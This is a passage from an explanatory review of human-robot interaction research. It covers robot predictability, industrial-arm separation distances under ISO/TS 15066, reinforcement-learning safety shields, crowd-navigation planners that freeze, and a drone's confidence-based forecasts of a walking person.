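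If the waiting cart misjudges the doorway one time in five, the figure falls to 74 per cent. If it misjudges the doorway three times in ten, the figure falls to 66 per cent and the advantage is gone. Adaptation can therefore raise observer predictability if the robot judges the situation accurately enough.

The example also assumes that the onlooker can see whether the doorway is occupied, whereas the nurse couldn't see the child ahead of the corridor robot. The four studies differed in how much people could see of what the robot was responding to.

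| Study | What made the robot change its behaviour | Could the person see it? | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheunemann and colleagues | Continual updates to its networks | No | Some preferred the frozen version |
| Vogelgesang and colleagues | A language model's choice, based on the person and the room | Partly | Two of three preferred the script |
| Hostettler and colleagues | The person's distance from the arm | Yes | 15 of 16 preferred the adaptive arm |
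| Liu and colleagues | The person's choice of task | Yes | Most adaptive robot preferred |

In the two studies where people liked adaptation best, they could see its cause and could also control it by stepping back or choosing another task. Seeing the cause may explain their preference, but this is only a hypothesis, because the studies also differed in the robot, the job, the speed and the delays. A proper test would keep the robot's behaviour the same and vary only whether people can see what it is responding to. The results still cast doubt on the claim that adaptation always makes a robot less predictable to the people around it.

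### Feeling able to predict a system

Participants' remarks about a robot's predictability are useful only if people can tell how well they predict what it will do. Schuff and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels to people. They started with 60 statements and cut them to six after expert reviews, interviews and a study with 200 people. The six statements cover whether people have seen enough of the system, whether its behaviour has a consistent pattern with reasons they can identify, and whether they can tell what it will do. People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

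The researchers tested the scale on classifiers, not robots. The first study used a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes, and ratings on the scale differed between versions designed to be more or less predictable. The second study, with another 200 people, used a classifier that judged whether a restaurant review was positive by adding up scores for its words. Participants saw 20 examples and then predicted the classifier's answers for new sentences.

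People's sense of how well they could predict the classifier had almost no correlation with how well they did (*r* = 0.05, *p* = 0.48). The earlier finding that randomness made predictions worse without making people feel less able to predict came from two groups of 25 who saw versions with random noise in the word scores. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest drop in how able people felt to predict.

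In a fuller statistical model that also accounted for trust, the type of explanation shown and several other factors, people who felt more able to predict the classifier did moderately better (*p* = 0.01), while people who trusted it more did worse. People who felt able to predict the classifier also tended to trust it (*r* = 0.56), so the two associations may have cancelled out, leaving the simple correlation near zero. A high score alone is weak evidence that someone can predict the system, though it may help when combined with other measurements.

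Schuff and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the noise because they had their own opinion of whether each review was positive. People may have mistaken that opinion for an understanding of the classifier. They had no similar opinion about the coloured shapes.

People near a robot could make the same mistake, since they have their own ideas about what careful motion looks like in an arm or polite motion in a cart. The tea makers may have made it when they rated the most helpful motion as the most predictable. The effect could be much larger or smaller with robots, and the researchers don't assume that their figures will hold for more complex systems or longer use.

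### Asking people to forecast

A better test would be to ask people what the robot is about to do. A researcher could pause the robot, or a video of it, and ask which side it will pass on or whether it will stop, then let it continue and check the answer. The route-planning study described earlier used this approach, with 200 people guessing the order of a robot's remaining stops.

The person should also fill in a questionnaire, because their confidence may not match how well they predict the robot. Someone who predicts well but feels unsure may keep looking back at the robot, as some of the tea makers did, while someone who is overconfident may stand in the wrong place.

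The scoring has to account for easy guesses. If a robot stops in 95 encounters out of 100, someone who always answers "stop" will be right 95 per cent of the time without having learned when it drives on. The test needs enough encounters in which the robot drives on to show whether people can recognise them.

The test also needs repeating. Participants in all four robot comparisons used each version for only minutes, yet their responses changed even in that time. In the on-screen study, for example, their preference for the predictive robot grew. Hostettler and colleagues found that people's pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were smaller during the assembly than during the trial beforehand. The task had also changed, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference. A test on the first day measures how well a hospital visitor can predict the robot, but the hospital would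 have to repeat it some months later to measure how well a nurse can.

### When an update makes experience misleading

A nurse who has learned a robot's habits can lose the benefit of that knowledge if the robot's software changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem with a game in which an AI adviser labelled objects as defective or not. The adviser was right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors followed a rule that players could discover, such as being wrong about every blue square. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned them nothing.

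After 75 of the 150 objects, some players received an update that raised the adviser's accuracy to 85 per cent but introduced new errors. These teams did worse than teams that received no update, because the players had to relearn when to trust the adviser. An equally accurate update that introduced no new errors improved results.

Under these payoffs, a more accurate adviser can greatly reduce the earnings of someone who relies on experience. A player who has learned the old errors accepts 80 labels in every 100, all of them correct, and earns $3.20. Suppose, as an extreme illustration, that the update corrects every old error but makes new ones only among the objects the player trusts. The player still accepts 80 labels, but 15 are now wrong, so the earnings fall to 20 cents. The player also still ignores the adviser on the blue squares, where it is now always right.

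Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the illustration the score is 65 out of 80, or 0.81, which is low enough to wipe out almost all of the player's earnings. When they retrained real classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, overall performance improved every time, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

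One remedy is to penalize the new version during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

The same approach would only partly work for a robot, because a robot's behaviour can change without becoming wrong. If a corridor robot that used to pass people on the left now passes them on the right, both versions may be equally safe and quick. The compatibility score would be perfect, but the nurse would still step the wrong way. To protect what she has learned, the score would have to count changes in behaviour as well as new errors. The researchers also tried penalising any departure from the old version's outputs, which comes closer to counting those changes but also pushes the new version to copy the old one's mistakes.

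The game used an adviser, not a robot, but Bansal and colleagues point to similar problems with over-the-air updates to Tesla's Autopilot. Cowling's retrained arms also changed a good deal between versions, but his tests had no regular users whose expectations the change could upset. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give the same people the same forecasting test before and after an update. If their predictions got worse, they would need to know what had changed before working beside the robot again, even if the new version had a higher success rate.

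## A factory arm that stops before a person can reach it

A robot can avoid hitting people without predicting what they will do. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track how far the nearest person is from an industrial arm, and the arm stops before that person can reach it. The method assumes only a limit on how fast a person can approach. The arm stops at the same distance for a worker walking to the coffee machine as for one lunging for a dropped screwdriver, because either could turn towards it at any moment. Wrong guesses about people did little harm with Liu and colleagues' on-screen robot, but a heavy arm needs a more dependable method.

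### From fences to shared workspaces

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) noted in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066 that jobs in which a person has to step in often could not be automated if people had to be kept away from running robots. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, had already listed four ways for people and robots to share a space. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard gave no details of how to implement them.

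ISO/TS 15066 supplied those details. The robot can stand still while a person is in the shared space, the person can guide it by hand, or the robot can keep its distance through speed and separation monitoring. A fourth method, *power and force limiting*, lets the robot touch people but limits how hard.

In 2025, ISO moved most of these requirements into the second part of ISO 10218, which covers the installation of robots in working cells. The distance calculation is now normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to use it. The figures for tolerable contact are still only guidance. ISO (2025) also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be collaborative. The same arm may pose little danger when it carries a box of tissues but may need quite different protection when it carries a hot metal bolt. ISO/TS 15066 remains in force, though ISO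 has marked it for revision.

The new edition applies to workplaces that only working adults may enter. It excludes healthcare, household robots and places open to the public, so it would cover neither the tea robot in the hospital corridor nor the child who runs out in front of it.

### The protective distance, term by term

The bound rests on the *protective separation distance*, the smallest gap allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as

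*S*_p = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

The table gives a worked example for an arm at two speeds. The person walks straight towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react. It then brakes evenly, taking 0.3 seconds to stop from the higher speed and 0.1 seconds from the lower. All the inputs except the walking speed are invented.

| Term | What it covers | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
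|---|---|---|---|
| *S*_h | Person's travel while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| *S*_r | Arm's travel before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| *S*_s | Arm's travel while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125 m |
| *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r | Allowances for intrusion and measurement error | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| *S*_p | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | about 0.66 m |

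The intrusion allowance *C* is the distance that part of a person, such as an outstretched hand, can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. *Z*_d and *Z*_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, respectively.

At the higher speed, the person's movement accounts for more than half the distance. Cutting the arm's speed by three-quarters therefore reduces the distance by only about 45 per cent. Even an arm that moved very slowly and could stop almost instantly would need 0.46 metres to cover the allowances and the distance a person moves during the reaction time.

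The figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from another ISO standard. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) cite it as the worst-case walking speed in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. An installation can instead measure how fast people are actually moving, but *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reports that most installations do not.

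The calculated distance is only as accurate as the figures used for the robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm moving at 5 metres per second, before any allowance for intrusion or for error in the person's position. It assumes that the arm stops in 100 milliseconds and within 50 millimetres. An arm braking evenly from that speed would travel 250 millimetres in that time, raising the total to about 0.44 metres. The example also allows only 4 milliseconds, or two cycles of the arm's control loop, for the reaction, whereas Bajrami and colleagues count everything from the scanner's response to the moment the brakes engage.

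### Running, hidden people and flying parts

The worked example assumes a walking person. If someone instead runs straight at the arm at 3 metres per second and crosses the 1.19-metre boundary while the arm is at full speed, the two meet about 0.3 seconds later, with the arm still moving at 0.28 metres per second. This happens even if the sensors make no errors and nobody's hand gets past the boundary unseen, which leaves all 0.3 metres of the allowances as extra stopping distance. Under those conditions, the arm would stop before contact with someone approaching at up to 2.35 metres per second.

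The arm also has to detect the person. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes a system that monitors distances between points on the robot and points on a person's body, and warns that the system may misjudge these distances if something blocks its view. Under ISO/TS 15066, the arm must stop if its safety controls detect a failure in themselves, and it may resume only after a deliberate restart with the operator outside the shared space. But a person hidden behind a pallet does not register as a failure of the controls, so does not trigger this stop.

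Stopping the arm does not stop a part that has slipped from its gripper. ISO lists lost workpieces and ejected parts as hazards that the installer must assess separately. The installer must also consider people's reflex reactions to the arm.

The bound does not prevent someone from walking into a stationary arm and bruising an elbow. Stopping is still a reasonable fallback for an arm bolted to the floor, and the 2025 edition requires the arm to hold a safe position if its power fails. A humanoid that has to balance cannot rely on the same fallback.

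### Allowing contact but limiting its force

Power and force limiting can protect a person the sensors have missed, because the limits apply whether or not anyone is detected. The installer has to work out which part of the body the robot might hit and whether that part could move away.

In *transient contact*, the body part can recoil, as when an arm knocks someone's shoulder in open space. In *quasi-static contact*, the robot traps the body part against something, as when it pins a hand to a table. The guidance gives limits on force and pressure for both types of contact across 29 regions of the body. Hartmann and colleagues describe these limits as pain thresholds, and they expect that having to measure forces and pressures will make installation more expensive. Installers can reduce the pressure by rounding the robot's edges, padding it or spreading the contact over a larger area.

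The assumption made about people is now how much contact they can tolerate, rather than how fast they walk. ISO warned in the 2016 specification that it expected the limits to change in later editions, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition kept the existing values.

Gentle contact generally requires slow movement. Installers typically set one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at a workplace, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. This lengthens every cycle, even when nobody is near. Hartmann and colleagues therefore expect distance monitoring, or plain separation, to remain the better choice for many fast jobs.

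An installation can combine the two methods. In *Safe physical HRI*, the robot slowed to a speed chosen to meet the contact limits once a person came within 1.58 metres, and stopped when the person's head came within 0.85 metres. The system could treat the head differently from a hand, which is less sensitive to a blow.

### What the stops cost

A bound that doesn't account for people's intentions will stop the arm even for people who don't intend to interact with it. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75 per cent said safety standards limited the performance of robots working near people. They named ISO/TS 15066 more often than any other standard.

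Bajrami and colleagues studied the problem in two working factory cells. In each cell, a laser scanner stopped the arm when a person was in an inner field and slowed it when a person was in an outer field. A camera recorded people's movements over several shifts. Workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the workpiece and seldom entered much of the rest of the safety zone.

With a smaller inner field, passers-by trigger fewer stops, but the arm has to move more slowly or brake harder. At the braking rate in the worked example, a field of 0.9 metres would limit the arm to about 0.65 metres per second.

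To choose between fields, the researchers replayed the recorded movements against each one, counted the stops it would have caused, and looked for the lowest value of

*c*_s λ + *c*_p (1 − *v* / *v*_nom)

Here λ is the rate of stops, *v* is the speed the field allows and *v*_nom is the arm's normal speed. The constants *c*_s and *c*_p give the cycle time lost to stopping and to running slowly.

In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Across both cells, productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent during the test. Confidentiality agreements keep the underlying data private, and with only two cells, other changes in the factories could account for some of the gain.

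The recordings did not weaken the worst-case bound, because every field the method considers must still satisfy the full distance formula. If the camera misjudges the traffic, the arm may stop more often than necessary, but it will still stop in time. Statistical forecasts can instead shorten the required distance, but the bound is then only probabilistic.

Slowing in stages can recover some of the lost time. Suppose a passer-by spends five seconds one metre from the arm in the worked example:

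- An arm that can only run at full speed or stop loses all five seconds, plus the time it takes to restart.
- An arm that drops to 0.25 metres per second loses the equivalent of 3.75 seconds.
- An arm that keeps recalculating the distance, and brakes at the same rate from any speed, can continue at about 0.78 metres per second. It loses only 1.1 seconds.

The largest measured gains come from controllers of the last type. Bajrami and colleagues cite one by Scalera and colleagues, which continually resizes its safety zones and plans the quickest possible stop. It reduced total task time by up to 60.8 per cent compared with fixed zones, and by up to 26.5 per cent compared with another method with changing zones. Researchers usually run such tests in simulation or with a single laboratory arm, and they assume that the system already knows where the person is, so the results probably overstate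 what a busy factory would gain.

The arm in Bajrami and colleagues' cells increased its speed steadily with a person's distance, from zero at the edge of the inner field to full speed at the edge of the outer field. The researchers chose this rule partly because a safety assessor could easily understand it. A worker who knows the rule should also find the arm's changes in speed easy to understand, unless somebody she can't see causes the arm to slow down.

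Factories may not want an arm that changes its limits often. Any change to an approved safety setup requires a new risk assessment, and the two companies in the study were reluctant to reopen theirs. In the German survey, only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to reassess a working installation using recorded data. ISO/TS 15066 requires the safety settings to have protection against unauthorised edits and an identifier, such as a checksum, that reveals any change.

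### Checking a stop before each movement

A fixed safety field works well for an arm that repeats a programmed path. But a learned controller may produce a new movement each time, and nobody can inspect all the possible movements beforehand. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) therefore place a *safety shield* between the controller and the arm. Their controller learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that earn more reward.

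The controller chooses a new target position for the joints about every 0.2 seconds. The shield works much faster, checking the movement every 4 milliseconds:

1. It plans the next short piece of movement towards the target, followed by a complete stop.
2. It calculates the space the arm could sweep through before coming to rest.
3. It calculates the person's reachable set over the same period.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm carries out that piece of movement. If they do, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check.

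The arm starts at rest, and it begins each piece of movement only after the shield has checked a stop to follow it. By induction, the arm always has a safe way to stop, whatever the controller chooses next. To make the check fast enough, the shield represents the arm and the person as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Each check took an average of half a millisecond on a laptop.

The guarantee assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second and that the system can measure every joint's position within a known error. It also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, though Thumm and Althoff point to a method that accounts for deviations. A joint turning at the arm's top speed takes a little over 0.2 seconds to stop, and in that time a person's hand could move more than 40 centimetres. Because the system tracks the hand's current position, the arm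 can work closer to the person than it could with a fixed field. The shield can also work with simpler sensors such as light curtains, but the arm must then stay further away from people.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a six-jointed arm at a workbench. A simulated person, animated from a recording of a real one, walked up to the bench and used a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. The controller caused a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of attempts without the shield and in none with it. Both versions ended up reaching the target about 65 per cent of the time, although the unshielded controller learned slightly faster.

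In about 10 per cent of attempts with the shield, the person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way. The success rate does not measure how much the stops delayed the arm, because an arm that arrived just before the time limit counted the same as one that arrived quickly.

In another experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unshielded controller collided in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter of attempts after that. It never learned to get round the person, but the shielded controller did. A collision ended the attempt, so preventing collisions probably gave the shielded controller more chance to find a way round. The researchers had also tried penalising the unshielded controller heavily for collisions, but this did not improve its training.

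These results come from one recorded activity, with small changes to the person's position and starting time. The animated person could not step back, hurry past or learn to wait for the arm. The guarantee does not depend on such reactions, as long as people stay within the speed limit, but the success rates might. A real worker who noticed that the arm always stopped for her might lean across it more often, and the arm would then get less done.

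The shield also does little to make the arm easier to anticipate. In an emergency stop, the arm keeps to the path it was already taking, but it can brake five times as hard as it does in normal movement. The controller can choose a new target several times a second, and the shield doesn't favour targets a person would expect.

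## A mobile robot in a crowd

A factory arm that stops whenever someone could reach it loses a few seconds at a time, because the person soon walks away. A mobile robot crossing a busy canteen always has somebody near it, so under the same rule it might never get across. Designers therefore have to make assumptions about where people will go, and they disagree about whether to assume that people will make room for the robot.

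### How a robot freezes

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe what they call the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, even though a safe one usually exists, and the robot stands still or makes needless manoeuvres.

Suppose that two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor three metres wide, each in the middle of their own half, and that the robot's planner allows for each of them drifting up to half a metre per second to either side. After 1.5 seconds, each person's possible positions span 1.5 metres, and together they cover the corridor from wall to wall. A robot half a metre wide runs out of room after one second, even if we ignore the width of the people. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, attribute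 freezing partly to this "uncertainty explosion", in which the combined forecasts block every movement.

Trautman and Krause argued that neither the forecasts for individual walkers nor the uncertainty in those forecasts had much to do with freezing. Other researchers had tried to prevent freezing by narrowing the forecasts, either by modelling individual walkers in more detail or by capping how far the forecasts could spread. But in one of Trautman and Krause's experiments, a planner with artificially narrowed forecasts was still highly overcautious.

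Suppose five people walk abreast and fill the corridor, and the robot knows exactly what path each would take if it weren't there. The forecast contains no gap, so the robot stops or turns back. But the five would probably bunch up to let it through, as they would for a trolley. A perfect forecast would include that reaction, which depends on what the robot does, so the planner can't forecast the people's paths first and choose the robot's afterwards.

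Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, notes that a planner that underestimates how much people will cooperate is overcautious, and one that overestimates it is overaggressive.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

The proposed cure is to treat the robot as one more pedestrian and forecast everybody's path at once. In 2013, Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, described a version for a university cafeteria:

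1. For each person, the planner computes a probability distribution over whole paths. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a model that gives a most likely curve and a measure of how far the real path may stray from it.
2. The distribution includes several possible destinations. The researchers had recorded where people lingered, how often they went from one spot to another and how long they took.
3. The planner builds a similar distribution for the robot, using the robot's actual destination.
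4. It draws many combinations of paths, with one path for each person and one for the robot.
5. It gives each combination a weight, which is low if any two paths come too close at the same moment.
6. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the best combination. The planner then updates everyone's position and starts again.

In symbols, the probability of a combination is proportional to

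ψ × P(robot's path) × P(first person's path) × P(second person's path) × …

The weight ψ is the product of 1 − α exp(−*d*/2*h*²) over every pair and every time step. Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly that margin counts.

This example uses invented numbers. A robot and a person meet head-on, and each can go straight, take a small step aside or take a large one. Considered separately, each has a 70 per cent chance of going straight, 25 per cent of taking a small step and 5 per cent of taking a large one.

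| Person | Robot | Chance if independent | ψ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Straight | Small step | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.026 |
| Straight | Large step | 0.035 | 0.90 | 0.032 |
| Small step | Small step | 0.0625 | 0.90 | 0.056 |

In the best combination, the robot and the person each step aside a little. A planner that assumed the person would go straight could choose only among the first three rows, so it would pick the large step. A crowd seldom has room for that step, and without it the robot freezes.

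The robot's small step gives enough clearance only if the person takes one too. Replanning gives the robot a chance to correct itself, but it still chooses each move as if the forecast were right, and Trautman and colleagues say the forecast is presumably wrong.

Joint prediction also takes a lot of computation. Trautman estimates that covering the possibilities takes around 2 to the power 2*nT* samples for *n* people and *T* time steps, which is 2 to the power 100 for five people and ten steps. Trautman and Patel's planner (*Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, 2020) avoids most of this computation by adjusting whole distributions instead of sampling individual paths, and it updates about every 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

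They also object to fixed settings such as *h* because these apply the same assumption about compromise to everyone. They instead estimate each person's "flexibility" from the spread of the forecast for that person. This is convenient, but a forecast may be wide either because the person would happily go either way or because the robot knows little about them. Someone wandering along with a phone, for example, can be hard to forecast and still not step aside.

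### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested their planners on real lunchtime crowds over about three months. The robot had to travel six metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. With the simplest planner, its top speed was 0.3 metres per second. Signs warned people about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Patrons hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers gave it camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

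An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, the operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe. The researchers collected 488 runs from around 800 attempts and do not explain what happened to the rest.

| Method | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecast for each person | 126 | 63% |
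| Joint prediction, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint prediction, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |
| Human operator steering remotely | 85 | None |

Joint prediction reduced unsafe runs by more than half, even without detailed knowledge of destinations. This is good evidence that modelling cooperation helps, though the operator's presence probably affected how people moved, and the researchers built the competing planner themselves.

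The planner with separate forecasts often failed because it avoided the crowd by creeping along the walls, which required more precise movement than the robot could manage. A fifth method, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped to avoid people, was safe by design but came closer to literal freezing. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and in effect waited for the lunch crowd to leave.

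Crowd density affected the safety of every method. The researchers normalised density so that 1 meant a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, so their figures may not match densities from other studies. With separate forecasts, more than half of runs were unsafe at densities of 0.3 and above. With the better joint planner, fewer than 30 per cent were unsafe at densities up to 0.65. The researchers describe this planner in their abstract as comparable with human operators near one person per square metre, but all five of its runs above 0.8 on the normalised scale were unsafe.

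The trials also showed that stopping can make a robot harder to understand. As Trautman and colleagues point out, people can't tell whether a motionless robot is switched off or waiting for them. When the robot was using the joint planner and its way was blocked, it turned on the spot while it searched for another route, which at least showed that it was still trying to go somewhere.

### Steering around places where the robot might freeze

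A robot can also try to avoid getting stuck without relying on people to make room. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel et al., 2020) uses a depth camera to track people and predict where each will be a moment later. It picks out those whose movement will bring them closer to the robot and draws the smallest convex shape around their predicted positions, called the *potential freezing zone*, like a rubber band around pegs.

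If the robot is about to enter the zone and come too close to the nearest of these people, it makes the smaller of two turns, either the smallest one that avoids the zone or one toward that person's current position. If it heads toward the person, they have moved on by the time it gets there, so it passes behind them.

The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. Above that density, a separate collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, the combined system reached its goal without a collision in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 10 to 40 per cent for three other methods. The paper claims that the combined system had the best success rate in all four scenarios, but in one of them a competing method succeeded in 70 per cent of runs and the combined system in 60 per cent.

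The results for freezing look much stronger. A simulated person walked towards the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it. The robot froze, meaning that it got stuck or oscillated for more than ten seconds, every time with the other methods and never with Frozone. However, the researchers measured freezing with only one pedestrian at a time, so this result is weak evidence of how Frozone would perform in a crowd.

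They also ran the system on two real robots but reported no figures. They remark that real people generally cooperate, which makes the task easier, and concede that no robot can always avoid freezing without such help. A year later, in *CoMet*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2021) called Frozone conservative and unsuitable for crowds above its density limit. Their own method assumes that people in dense crowds will cooperate. It estimates how closely the members of a group belong together, then steers the robot around groups of friends but lets it pass between strangers.

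### What recent trials measure

Newer papers do not settle how often robots freeze, partly because they measure freezing differently. *TASC* (2026) treats a run as frozen if the robot neither arrives nor hits anything within 20 seconds. *HiCrowd* (2026) measures the share of time steps at which the robot's speed is zero. A robot that pauses ten times for a second each but still arrives within 20 seconds would score badly on the *HiCrowd* measure, though *TASC* would not count the run as frozen.

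Simulations can also make a planner look safer than it is if the simulated people step aside too readily. Trautman and Patel tested a planner that never collided in one popular simulator but was unsafe in 17 per cent of runs on recordings of real pedestrians. A method based on deep reinforcement learning, which had also recorded no collisions in its developers' tests, was unsafe equally often. The rate could be lower with live pedestrians, because people in recordings can't react to the robot.

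Current navigation software can fail even in a sparse simulated crowd. *EvoPlan* (2026) added pedestrians to a simulated factory in which the robot used Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package. The robot had no collisions with ten people present, but averaged about 2.5 per run with 50, a density of only one person per 24 square metres. The paper describes this as graceful degradation because the results worsened gradually, but that collision rate would probably be unacceptable in a hospital.

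Trials with real robots often leave out difficult conditions. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) compared four navigation models in real surroundings and dropped the crowd scenario because all four did worse in it. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) criticises many dense-crowd demonstrations for reporting neither controlled densities nor tests at densities beyond those used in training. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), ten young men walked towards a robot in a hall about 3.2 metres wide, with instructions to react as they would to a bicycle on a pavement. That is a reasonable way to study mutual avoidance, but it can't show whether people would avoid the robot without being asked.

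### When people learn that the robot yields

Someone who has learned that a mobile robot always gives way has less reason to make room for it, just as the factory worker might lean across a robot arm that always stops for her.

Suppose that a person and a robot reach a doorway together. Waiting costs the person *w*. Going first costs nothing if the robot yields and *c* if it doesn't. If the robot yields with probability *q*, a person who cares only about these costs will go first whenever

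(1 − *q*) × *c* < *w*

If waiting takes three seconds and a bump is as bad as losing a minute, the person will go first when the robot yields more than 95 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain to yield, the expected loss from a bump is zero and the person has no reason to wait. A worst-case bound like those used on factory arms comes close to giving people this certainty, at least once they have learned how the robot behaves.

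The robot's average wait at the doorway rises steeply with the number of people passing through. Suppose people arrive at random, nobody waits for the robot, and it needs five clear seconds to get through. It then waits about 8 seconds on average when 20 people arrive per minute, and about 140 seconds when 60 do.

Real people are often kinder than this. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a street study in which a hidden operator controlled the robot, passers-by stepped in 29 times in 15.5 hours to help a robot that appeared uncertain. Judging by the reported foot traffic, roughly 12,000 people walked past at two of the sites in 12 hours, and 24 of them helped. Most people did not help, but one helper is enough, and helping a robot takes more effort than letting it pass.

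Some people get in a robot's way for fun. In one cafeteria, a patron noticed the robot turning to find a clear path and kept moving to stay in front of it, which the researchers called the "robot dance". *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites early observations of children who discovered that they could interfere with a robot's movement by playing with its sensors, as well as reports of a "halting problem" in self-driving cars and robots. At least one benchmark now includes such behaviour. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) has a scenario in which a "curious person" follows the robot and blocks its path.

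These cases show that people sometimes obstruct robots, but not how often it happens, how much time the robots lose, or whether regular users learn to take advantage of them. The cafeteria trials lasted long enough for regular patrons to learn, but the paper does not report whether their behaviour changed.

Play also differs from the doorway game, because a child who blocks a robot does it to enjoy the reaction, not to save three seconds. A robot that responded less predictably might be more fun.

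### The case against random refusals

The inequality suggests that the robot could discourage exploitation by occasionally refusing to yield. With the values above, refusing just over 5 per cent of the time would make waiting worthwhile for people. But the refusals have to be real, because anyone who tests the robot will find out if it always brakes at the last moment.

When the robot refuses to give way, it drives on towards someone who may not have seen it. The people most likely to be hit are those who never took part in the game, such as a small child or a patient with poor sight. Making the robot light and padded could make contact harmless, but it would also weaken the threat. If a bump annoys a person only as much as a six-second delay, the robot has to refuse more than half the time. A heavy robot could refuse rarely, but each refusal would be dangerous.

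Random refusals would also make the robot harder to predict for people who had always given it room. The nurse who works beside it would have to keep watching it in case it refused.

A fixed rule for taking turns seems more promising. The robot might let people through for ten seconds, signal that it is about to move, then creep forward while still stopping before contact. People could learn the rule, and the polite majority would know when to wait. None of the studies above tested such a rule. It wouldn't help against someone determined to stand in the way, so the robot would have to call staff in that case.

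## A drone that tracks its confidence in its forecast of a walking person

The cafeteria robot chose each move as if its forecast were right and corrected its mistakes by replanning. A robot can also keep checking its forecasts and give people more room when they begin to fail. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) did this with a small drone crossing a room where a person was walking. The drone's model assumes that she takes the shortest route to a known destination. If she steps around a coffee spill that the model doesn't include, the forecast will be wrong, and the drone has to detect this before it gets too close to her.

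### The value of a sideways step

The arm that reached for a bottle relied on a model of a watcher who expects efficient motion. The drone uses nearly the same mathematics to model a person who moves efficiently. Each step she could take has a value *Q*, which is minus the length of the step, minus the distance left to her destination afterwards. The probability that she takes step *u* is

P(*u*) = exp(β*Q*(*u*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*u*′))

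where the sum covers every step available to her. This is a *noisily rational* model, because the best step is the likeliest but every other step keeps some probability.

The coefficient β sets how quickly the probability falls as steps get worse. Suppose the destination is five metres away and the person moves one metre at a time. A step straight ahead has a *Q* of −5, and a step directly sideways has a *Q* of about −6.1. If β is 10, the sideways step is about 60,000 times less likely than the straight one. If β is 0.05, it is about 5 per cent less likely, and if β is zero, all steps are equally likely.

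Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient and take a low value to mean that a person acts almost at random. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who walks round a spill is behaving sensibly, and her steps look irrational only because the model leaves out the spill. The formula stays the same, but β is no longer a fixed trait of the person, so it can be high while she crosses the room, low near the spill and high again afterwards.

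### One step off the path

The drone can't observe β directly, so it spreads its belief over about ten possible values. After each step the person takes, it applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(observed step | β)

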